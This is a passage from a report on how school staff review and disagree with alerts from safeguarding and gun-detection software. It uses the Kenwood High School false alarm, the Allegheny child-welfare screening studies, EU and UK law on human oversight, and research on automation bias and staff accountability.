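| Seek a second view | The DSL is unsure, or a colleague knows the pupil better | The colleague reads the evidence before hearing the DSL's opinion |
| Escalate | The evidence points to serious harm or immediate danger | The DSL passes on the evidence together with her doubts |

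Speaking to the pupil is often the quickest way to resolve doubt, but the adult should be someone the pupil knows and should ask an open question. An adult who asks Daniel "How are things going?" gives him room to talk about his friends, which he may not do if asked "Did you mean this?" because he can just say no and leave.

The DSL should record a reason for whatever she decides by choosing from a short list and adding one line that names the evidence. The list could be "innocent explanation", "wrong person", "real but less urgent" and "already known to staff". The last two are not false alarms. If staff were already supporting Daniel through a bad month and the DSL closed a new alert as a false alarm, the vendor and the next person to open his file would wrongly think there had been no real concern.

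Finally, the correction has to reach everyone who might act on the alert, including the vendor's night staff, any police officer who received it and any relative the school has already phoned. Leah's mother took a worrying call on a Tuesday night and deserves a follow-up call once the school knows more. Any pupil who was questioned or searched because of an alert should also hear the outcome.

### How much effort disagreement should take

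One-click dismissal lets a DSL correct an obvious mistake in a second, which helps when most alerts are false. But after dismissing forty false alerts, she can dismiss a genuine one with just as little thought, and the click doesn't record her reason.

Requiring a reason would take fairly little time, about an hour a month for the invented school's 117 alerts at 30 seconds each. The software should require one whatever staff decide, or those who are tired or fear blame will escalate to avoid the form. The form also has to be short, since people will learn to type "n/a" in a long one.

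Requiring a second person to approve each dismissal can prevent some misses, but it adds work. The invented school has 18 real alerts and 99 false ones each month. If the DSL wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones and correctly dismisses 80% of the false ones, she closes 81 alerts, about two of them real. If an equally skilled deputy rereads all 81 and judges independently, the misses fall from about 22 a year to about 2. But the deputy also reopens about 16 false alarms a month, and at five minutes per alert the rereading takes nearly seven hours. The real benefit would be smaller, since both of them read the same text and the deputy knows that the DSL has already dismissed it. In Allegheny County, staff still rejected the mandatory label fairly often even though a supervisor had to approve it. Nobody appears to have compared these designs in a school.

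Requiring equal effort to accept or reject an alert, as Daniel's redesigned screen does, is a sensible default for most alerts, but it doesn't account for how much harm a wrong decision could do. Closing a "high" self-harm alert and sending police to a pupil's home can both do serious harm if the DSL is wrong, so a second person should review either decision when there is time. A quiet check needs no approval because a mistaken one does so little harm. If someone may be in danger now, staff should call for help first and write the reason afterwards.

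### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. One of them, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos. The school's cameras were connected to Gun Detect, Omnilert's software for detecting objects that resemble firearms, which flagged Allen. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later attributed the alert to a combination of his hand movements and the object's position and reflectiveness. The students' lawyers allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

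Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's Department of School Safety then validates or cancels each alert, and calls the police only for validated alerts. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The times below come from the district, except for the dispatch time, which is from the students' complaint as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

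| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
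| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students allege that at least six police cars came, and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead reports that officers searched only one student, and that the cancellation came after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline.

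An automatic cancellation notice had gone to everyone who received the alert, but the principal did not notice it at first. According to the Baltimore Banner, a local news organisation, she opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general's office found that zooming in like this on a phone could lead someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoke to the police before she noticed the cancellation. By then the police had cleared the school grounds.

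The office also looked at who received the alert, which went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Investigators recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. WMAR-2 News also reports a finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

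The evidence on training is less clear. District staff told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the office could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary, reports a finding that this principal had received no Omnilert training. The office recommended training executive staff and police twice a year. The district said in November 2025 that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners.

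Better training might have led the principal to ring the safety office until someone answered. The display problem seems more basic, because her phone gave her a detailed picture of a possible gun and a separate message that it was nothing. A safer link would open the alert's current status, with "Cancelled at 7:06 after review" across the image. That alone would not have been enough, because according to the complaint the principal sent the officer a screenshot, which can't be updated. The software could also print the time, the words "Not yet reviewed" and the safety office's number on every image, so that any copy would include them.

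Her doubts may also not have reached the responding police. UA.News reports that she told the school resource officer that the object might not be a weapon. Six minutes later, an officer arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the precinct had known that the call began with a software alert and that the person reporting it was unsure, someone could have checked the alert's status or asked an adult at the school to look outside. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and that responding officers know when a call originated from AI.

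If fewer people received alerts, fewer could restart a response by mistake. But a principal might then learn of a real gun a minute or two late. The system could instead tell her that the safety office is reviewing an alert at her school, and send her the image only if the office validates it. If nobody in the office responds within a minute, she should receive the alert and the authority to decide.

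The four students filed suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. They want damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on their claims. One of their lawyers told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that the case is about "how human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That may be true of the responding officers, who the lawyers say had a picture of Allen with the bag. But the three reviewers did use their judgement and were right, and the procedure failed to get their decision to the people who needed it.

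Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him, according to the Banner. According to the complaint, the officer texted the principal after the search that it had been a bag of chips, with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". Anyone who decides how much weight to give the harm of a needless police response should ask people like Allen, as well as the staff who would make the call.

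### Reopening a cancelled alert

WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* quotes Omnilert as saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In the same report, the students' lawyer asks whether the principal had the authority to override the cancellation. By her own account, the principal did not know about the cancellation, so she was not overriding it. But another principal might know about a cancellation and correctly disagree with it.

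Reviewers sometimes cancel alerts by mistake, so a rule against reopening cancelled alerts would cause some real threats to be missed. The Lawyers' Committee suggests requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That seems right when the disagreement is about the same image, since the principal has no better view of it than the reviewers had. But if she has seen a gun through her office window, waiting for their agreement would be dangerous. She should call the police at once and report what she saw, even if the alert has been cancelled.

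Reopening can be easier for keyboard alerts because it usually leads to a conversation. Anyone with new information should be able to reopen one, and the screen should show them why it was closed. If the DSL closed Daniel's alert as schoolwork and a friend later says he has been giving away his things, the DSL needs to see both facts together. The software could also reopen a closed alert when the same pupil triggers a new one of the same kind within a fortnight. When an alert is reopened, the software should notify everyone who received the cancellation, or some of them will still believe there is nothing to worry about.

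### The clarinet, and what to tell the vendor

Omnilert's staff had approved the image of Allen before it reached the district. A similar check failed in December 2025 at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, where gun-detection software from ZeroEyes flagged a pupil carrying a clarinet and wearing a military-style costume for a dress-up day. ZeroEyes employs people to review such images before it alerts anyone, and its reviewers passed this one on as a possible rifle. The school went into lockdown and police arrived, but nobody was hurt. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying the pupil had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

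Sending the alert may have been reasonable given what the reviewers could see. They had seconds to judge a still image of someone in camouflage with a long dark object, and missing a real rifle could lead to many deaths. But almost any adult in the building could have told them about the dress-up day. A vendor's check is useful for filtering out false alerts caused by shadows and umbrellas, but it can't replace a check by someone who knows what is happening at the school. At Kenwood, district staff checked the image again and caught the vendor's error within two minutes.

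Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring in Baltimore County filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, leaving the rest for the second check. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. At those rates, 1,000 flagged objects would produce 40 alerts, and most likely none would need the police. The students' lawyers count more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, including some for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

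An alert with a less than 1% chance of needing the police is far below any plausible threshold for sending them, even if the software's own figure is 90%. Checking the image can still be justified. At a probability of 0.5%, it is justified if missing a gun would be more than 199 times as bad as checking an image needlessly, which it surely would be. The software can also miss guns. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert over its alleged failure to detect the gunman's weapon, although no court has established the claim.

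Schools should report both false alarms and missed concerns to the vendor. A false alarm report should include the alert's reference number, the category, the reason from the short list and, where possible, the matched phrase or image, but it doesn't need the pupil's safeguarding history. For a missed concern, someone at the school has to start the report, because there is no alert to attach it to. The contract should state how soon the vendor must reply and require it to explain what it changed as a result.

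Vendors should not adjust the software automatically whenever a school dismisses an alert. The software would learn from wrong dismissals too, and the school would lose the chance to notice its mistakes. It is safer for the vendor to look for patterns across many reports and to tell schools before changing a threshold. Someone who reads the corrections together may also find the kind of shared fault that Allegheny's workers did not discover while dealing with one case at a time.

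### What the law requires of human review

After the Kenwood incident, the district's superintendent told reporters that "humans have to verify" what the system flags, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. No general federal law in the United States defines what this verification must involve, so the students rely on their constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, and on claims such as negligence and false imprisonment. European and British law are more specific, though neither was written with safeguarding alerts in mind.

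Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

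These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Most school monitoring is probably outside that list. Its education entry covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. Software that looks for signs of self-harm in a pupil's documents does none of these things. A gun detector that alerts the police directly might fall under a different entry, which covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, but this is less likely if it only notifies school staff. Camera systems that identify pupils by their faces are much more likely to qualify. So are systems that infer emotions from faces or voices, though the Act bans these in schools except for medical or safety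 reasons.

The Act does not bind schools in England, but any school could copy Article 14 into a contract as a specification. Daniel's original screen would do poorly against it, since his DSL could disagree only by closing the window and writing to the vendor. At Kenwood, the three reviewers could disregard the alert and did, but Article 14 does not explicitly require that their decision reach everyone who has already seen the alert, so a school would have to add that requirement itself.

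In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

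The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Sending police to a pupil's home or referring the pupil to children's services could well count, but raising an alert for a DSL to read probably does not. If the DSL reads the essay, speaks to the teacher and is free to disagree, her involvement is clearly meaningful. If she escalates every "high" alert within seconds because the policy tells her to, a court might find that the software had taken the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that a company producing a credit score was itself taking an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score. British courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it.

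A school that let software contact the police or a parent without human review would face stricter rules. An alert about self-harm probably counts as health data, a special category with extra legal protection. A significant decision that relies on such data can be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Safeguarding children can meet the public-interest condition, but the school would still need to meet the condition about contracts or law.

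When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C gives the person affected the right to learn about it, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Once a DSL is meaningfully involved, those rights no longer apply, although a pupil can still ask the school to correct inaccurate data. Daniel would therefore have a clearer legal right to challenge a decision made by software alone than one made by his DSL. The school can make up for this by letting him read the claim in the alert, at a suitable moment and with an adult he trusts, and by putting his explanation beside it in the file.

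## Making it safe for staff to disagree

Suppose Daniel's DSL speaks to his English teacher, rereads the essay and decides there is nothing to worry about. The "No concern found" button is as big as the others, and she only has to write one line. She may still refer him to children's services, because her name will be on the record if she turns out to be wrong.

### What a mistake costs the person who makes it

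If she closes the alert and Daniel later harms himself, the log will show her name, the time and her reason. A reviewer will know what happened next, so the two lines that left her unsure will look like a warning she ignored. If she escalates the alert and Daniel is fine, the log will show that she followed the software's recommendation. His parents may be upset, but schools rarely investigate staff for being too careful.

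The formula for deciding when to respond to a doubtful alert shows how far this could distort her decision. With the earlier values for harm to the pupil, calling the police is better than doing nothing if the probability that the alert is real is above about 33%. Suppose the DSL instead weighs the consequences for herself, counting a needless call as 1 unit of embarrassment and a dismissed alert that proves real as 99 units of blame. Her threshold is then 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. At any probability between 1% and 33%, calling the police is better for her but worse for Daniel. This can affect her even if she isn't selfish, because she may find it hard to tell whether she is afraid for the child or afraid of being blamed.

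*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. This suggests that a designated safeguarding lead would worry more about sending police to a family needlessly than about leaving an alert unresolved. But closing an alert under her own name, with a reason, probably looks more like an action than leaving it unread does. If so, requiring a written reason for the school's records could lead some staff to leave alerts open when they ought to resolve them.

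Needless escalation can also have consequences for staff. The Kenwood students are suing individual officials as well as the district and the vendor. But that case involved armed police and four pupils in handcuffs, and most unnecessary phone calls home will never lead to a lawsuit.

### Pressure over overrides in Allegheny County

The closest study of how this pressure works took place at the Allegheny child-protection hotline. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors, apparently from the same visits that Cheng and colleagues used. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it.

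Most of the staff knew very little about how the score worked, although the county had used the tool for about five years. They remembered basic training on how to run it and view the result. The county publishes technical documents about the tool, but the tool's designers told staff little because they feared people would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted.

Staff found their own ways to learn how the tool scored families. Some bet on what a family's score would be before running the tool. Others ran it twice, once without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records mattered. They guessed many of the factors correctly but got some details wrong. For example, they believed larger families scored higher, when having more children slightly lowered the score. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the case. Experiences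 like this led some staff to distrust the tool altogether, which is a poor basis for deciding when a particular score is wrong.

Staff had better reason to disagree when they had information the tool lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff sent the case for investigation because of what the caller had said about a visiting relative. A DSL who knows that a class is studying *An Inspector Calls* is in a similar position.

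However, several staff felt they should not disagree too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of a fixed limit, but staff sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. The caseworkers who then had to investigate those families complained, and the supervisors could not easily explain why, because caseworkers never see the score.

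The override form made matters worse. Its designers wanted the written explanation to slow staff down and give them a way to report errors. Staff found it tedious and rarely heard back. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score had been right, and some people stopped sending feedback. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

These are the impressions of 13 people, so they can't show how many decisions the pressure changed. The pressure did not stop staff from disagreeing, since they rejected the mandatory label in between a fifth and a third of cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, which used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those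 in the middle, but they were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and did not account for the context.

The two studies may not conflict. A worker who follows a score against their own judgment because of the analytics team might admit it in a confidential interview but not in a case discussion. Agencies may also differ in how closely they watch overrides. Either way, the Allegheny interviews suggest that staff can treat a count as a target even if managers never set a target. A head teacher who mentions "nineteen overrides this month" should say what the number is for, or the DSL may assume that nineteen was too many.

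### Accountability for checking, for accuracy and for outcomes

The effect of accountability on DSLs seems to depend on what they have to answer for, so they may not need less of it. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* distinguishes scrutiny of the process a person used from scrutiny of the outcome. A DSL who is accountable for her process has to show that she read Daniel's essay, looked at his record and asked his teacher. If she is accountable for accuracy, somebody compares her judgements over many alerts with the best answers available. If she is accountable for outcomes, she has to answer for whatever happens to Daniel.

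Even a careful DSL will sometimes do badly on the last of these. The DSL in the invented school wrongly dismissed about 22 real alerts a year while correctly closing about 950 false alarms. If the school looked only at the misses, she would seem negligent about twice a month. The analytics meetings in Allegheny may have created another kind of accountability, in which staff felt they had to answer for how often they agreed with the tool.

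The experiments on accountability come from outside schools, and their results are mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this made no significant difference to how they performed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers pilots and students, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This link may not be causal, because a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check the instruments anyway.

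*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a small experiment in which 52 students identified targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not when they were accountable for their performance. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite earlier flight simulations in which participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for making accurate decisions.

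Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment gave less support for accountability. Participants chose between job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Those who read that the system could make errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly than the control group, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants. Telling a DSL that "the final decision is yours" establishes who is to blame for the decision, but may therefore do little to improve it.

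None of these experiments held anyone accountable for what later happened to a child, so the idea that blame for outcomes makes DSLs escalate too much is still a reasoned guess. It has some indirect support. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla accept that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but note that people may decide less well when they try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. A DSL may face this problem if she thinks governors want every "high" alert escalated. It seems best for a school to hold her accountable for her checks on each alert, and for her accuracy over many alerts.

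### Whether feeling safe with colleagues is enough

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a senior colleague, without suffering for it. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson popularised the idea through her work on teams in the 1990s. In a school with high psychological safety, a form tutor can challenge the head teacher's judgement of Leah and expect a proper conversation.

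It is less clear that psychological safety would help a DSL disagree with software. The software can't take offence, so closing an alert might be easy even in a school where nobody dares contradict the head. But the disagreement soon involves people, since a worried reviewer from the vendor may have phoned or the head may read the log later.

Interviews by Kawakami and colleagues suggest that a team can have psychological safety and still follow scores it doubts, although the study did not measure psychological safety. The hotline staff discussed scores openly. One supervisor described asking colleagues about a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. Yet some staff still agreed with scores against their judgement because they worried about the analytics team, not about one another. They had also begun to have fewer critical discussions about the tool, which may mean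 that pressure from above can make colleagues less open with one another too.

This is thin evidence from one office. A proper test would measure psychological safety in several schools and then see how staff responded to alerts known to be wrong, but nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, a school shouldn't assume that good results on a general staff survey mean its DSL feels free to close alerts. It could ask more specific questions, such as "Could you close a 'high' alert tonight without asking permission?" and "If you had good reasons and were still wrong, would the head teacher defend you?" The deputy and the technician should answer too, since they may be less confident than the DSL.

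### When a rule makes the decision

In some cases staff have little room to disagree, however safe they feel. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

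According to Lurye, the girl's mother says her daughter was interrogated, strip-searched and held overnight in a jail cell. A lawsuit by the girl's parents alleges that they could not speak to her until the next day. A court later put the girl under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

Tennessee had passed a zero-tolerance law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. As Lurye describes it, the law did not require an arrest, and someone still had to decide whether the joke was a threat. But reporting was fairly obviously the safer choice for staff, because they would break the law if they failed to report a real threat but not if they reported a bad joke. Having to report immediately also left little time to read the rest of the chat, where the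 teasing would have helped explain the joke.

After a school shooting, it often emerges that someone knew about a threat and kept quiet. A duty to report threats protects against staff who are too trusting or too busy to do so. A rule could keep most of that benefit while still requiring staff to read the surrounding conversation first, unless an attack could be minutes away. Districts that can't change the law can ask their lawyers in advance what counts as a threat, and can name the person who decides.

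Discretion can narrow even when the law does not demand a particular response, as in Polk County, Florida. Officers told public school board meetings that the district's school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act. This state law allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others, but it does not order one for every alert.

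That is about one case for every seven alerts. We can't tell from the figures how many of the 72 children were in real danger, and some of the examinations may have saved lives. But a lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that a very high number of children who are examined against their will remember it as traumatic. If alerts go first to people whose job is to deal with danger, those people may well have less reason to try a conversation before an examination.

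Software settings can remove discretion too. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged nudity in the work of a photography class, and the principal's office called the students in. The system had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts. Some students could show that it was a false alarm, but only because they had copies on their own devices. Officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. A school should not let its software delete the only evidence before a person has judged the alert, subject to any legal rules about holding sexual images of children.

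### A written right to disagree

Where staff do have discretion, they need to know that the school will respect how they use it. A school could add something like this to its safeguarding policy:

> The person responsible for an alert may depart from the software's recommendation, however severe the alert. They must record what they checked and why they made their decision. If the decision proves wrong, the school will judge it by what that person knew and could reasonably have found out in the time they had.

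The right to disagree should cover raising a "low" alert as well as lowering a "high" one. A deputy who knows the family and therefore escalates a mild-looking message needs the same protection as a DSL who closes an alert about a dramatic one. The right should not cover someone who closed an alert without reading it or made up a reason.

The head teacher can promise that the school will not discipline someone for a reasoned mistake, and that it will tell any outside review how many alerts that person had that day and what information the vendor supplied. The school cannot control what a court, an inquest or a professional regulator decides. Governors should also sign the decision about thresholds and staffing, so that a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) who missed one of 117 alerts does not have to justify why there were so many.

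There is no direct evidence that such a policy changes what staff do. Kupfer and colleagues found that a paragraph about who is responsible did not make people check more, which is a reason for modest expectations. Staff will probably believe the promise after somebody makes an honest mistake and the head teacher keeps it.

### Someone to ask and the time to ask them

Sharing a decision may make the blame easier for a nervous decision-maker to bear, but one experiment suggests that a second opinion won't necessarily catch errors. As Skitka reports in *Automation*, a study for NASA, 144 students took part in a flight simulation, either alone or in pairs. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events that needed a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Pairs made about as many errors as people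 working alone.

The second student in each pair had to watch the same screen while also doing 75 multiplication problems. A deputy DSL who glances at the same flagged sentence between lessons may be no more useful. A form tutor who has noticed Leah eating alone can add information that is not on the screen. The DSL should therefore choose the person who knows the pupil best, even if that person knows less about safeguarding. For difficult questions of procedure, a small school could arrange for its DSL and a neighbouring school's DSL to call each other, naming the pupil only if necessary.

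These conversations take time that the school has to find from something else. The invented school's alerts need 29 hours a month, or almost seven hours a week. If the DSL also teaches, someone else has to take some of her lessons, and the school needs to avoid using her review hours to cover for absent colleagues. Otherwise, mostly staff with spare time will be able to disagree.

The evidence that time and effort affect disagreement is indirect but fairly consistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Rosbach and colleagues found that an AI's estimates influenced pathologists more under time pressure, and that the pathologists relied on the AI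 more when they were more confident in their AI-assisted answers. A busy DSL's certainty is therefore not good evidence that she has checked enough.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) criticises most studies of people working with AI for testing a single decision in isolation, in a laboratory or online, when real child-welfare decisions depend on organisational pressure, time constraints and scarce resources. On this view, a school could copy the best screen from an experiment and get none of the benefit because its DSL is too busy to use it properly.

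### Practice with wrong alerts

Skitka's experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the automated aid against the gauges and map. A second learned that they must check it. A third learned that they must check every instruction, and was also taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions and the second followed 3.31, a difference that could have been due to chance. The third group followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

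Explaining the errors therefore reduced them more than ordering people to check did, though people with this training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training had no detectable effect on omission errors. A form tutor who has been taught about automation bias could still dismiss his worry about a girl's long sleeves because the dashboard shows nothing, so training needs to include cases in which there was no alert.

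Experiencing a mistake may work better than hearing about one. Kupfer and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports an experiment on loan decisions in which participants who had experienced a failure departed from the adviser's recommendation by about 50% more than those who had received only correct recommendations. But both groups underestimated how reliable the adviser had been for them, so practice with failures may also teach people to ignore good advice.

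A practice session should mix wrong alerts with right ones. A school might take twelve old alerts and remove the names. Perhaps six would be false alarms, including two marked "high", and six would be real concerns, including two marked "low". Staff would write down what they would do, then see what the school eventually learned and discuss which clues mattered. A thirteenth case could be a child whose problems never triggered an alert. The trainer should also explain what the software reads and what it ignores, so that staff don't have to guess this from the scores.

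Training once may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, but a short introduction could conceivably make a sceptical deputy trust the tool too much. Schools should also record who attends training. In Baltimore County, investigators could not verify the training because there were no attendance logs.

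Kahn and colleagues later compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received right or wrong advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. The main comparison used the easier rounds with advice from the AI. Across all of these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

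West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this training was responsible for the difference between the cadets and the public. The army had selected the cadets, who also did much better in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%) and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but other differences between the groups could explain it.

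The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, rejecting it in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1% for the public. In safeguarding, rejecting correct advice would sometimes mean missing a real concern. A school that judged its training only by how many false alarms staff closed could easily overlook these misses.

### Leaders who talk about their own mistakes

Staff learn whether it is safe to disagree by watching what happens to colleagues who do. A head teacher could begin a safeguarding meeting with an alert she closed herself, explain what she had checked, and say whether she would do the same again. Including one she got wrong would help, because hearing only about successful overrides mostly teaches staff that they may disagree only if they turn out to be right. She should remove any details that identify the pupil. The governors should hear such cases too.

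She should also reply when someone reports that an alert was wrong. The Allegheny staff stopped giving feedback at least partly because they had come to expect either silence or an explanation of why the score was right, though the length of the form may also have discouraged them. In a useful reply, she would explain what the vendor found and what will change, or admit that nothing will.

Leaders' public statements can also affect whether staff feel able to disagree. Lawrence officials said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member defended it in 2024 as a "trade for the greater good". She may be right, but an employee who hears only about the lives the software has saved might reasonably hesitate to record that they dismissed an alert. When leaders defend a product, they can also mention in the same meeting how many of its alerts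 turned out to be unfounded. These suggestions are reasoned guesses, since none of the experiments tested the effect of what leaders say.

### Whether human oversight only moves the blame

A more basic objection is that all this helps the vendor more than the staff. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The person protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A DSL who has six minutes and one sentence of text to go on, and whose name is in the log, would fit this description well.

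In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He says the policies also make flawed tools seem acceptable and let vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting the tool.

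The Tennessee case shows how easily responsibility for an alert's consequences can shift between a vendor and a school. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school system had not used the product as intended, and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". He has a point, since Gaggle did not arrest anyone. But Gaggle sold its product to schools in a state that required immediate reports to the police, and could have foreseen that some alerts would lead to arrests.

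One reply to Green is that removing the person would often be worse. Allegheny's staff investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and the reviewers at Kenwood rejected a false gun alert within two minutes. Another is that the blame need not fall on the nearest employee. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior people write procedures telling staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs. A school can apply this by recording who chose the vendor, the thresholds and the staffing, and by requiring the vendor in its contract to investigate errors and disclose its error rates.

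These replies work only if staff have real control. A written right to disagree would make a DSL's position worse if the school gave her no time to use it, because a reviewer could ask why she hadn't used it. She should be able to tell governors in writing that she can't review the alerts properly, and they should have to respond by adding hours, narrowing the monitoring or switching it off. Green's demand for evidence in advance is harder to meet. Almost nobody has tested whether school staff catch wrong alerts, so a governing body that accepted that demand would have good reason to wait before buying.

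## Checking whether staff question the tool well

A school that already has a tool can gather some of this evidence itself. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of alerts on which staff don't follow the tool's recommendation, but it shows very little on its own.

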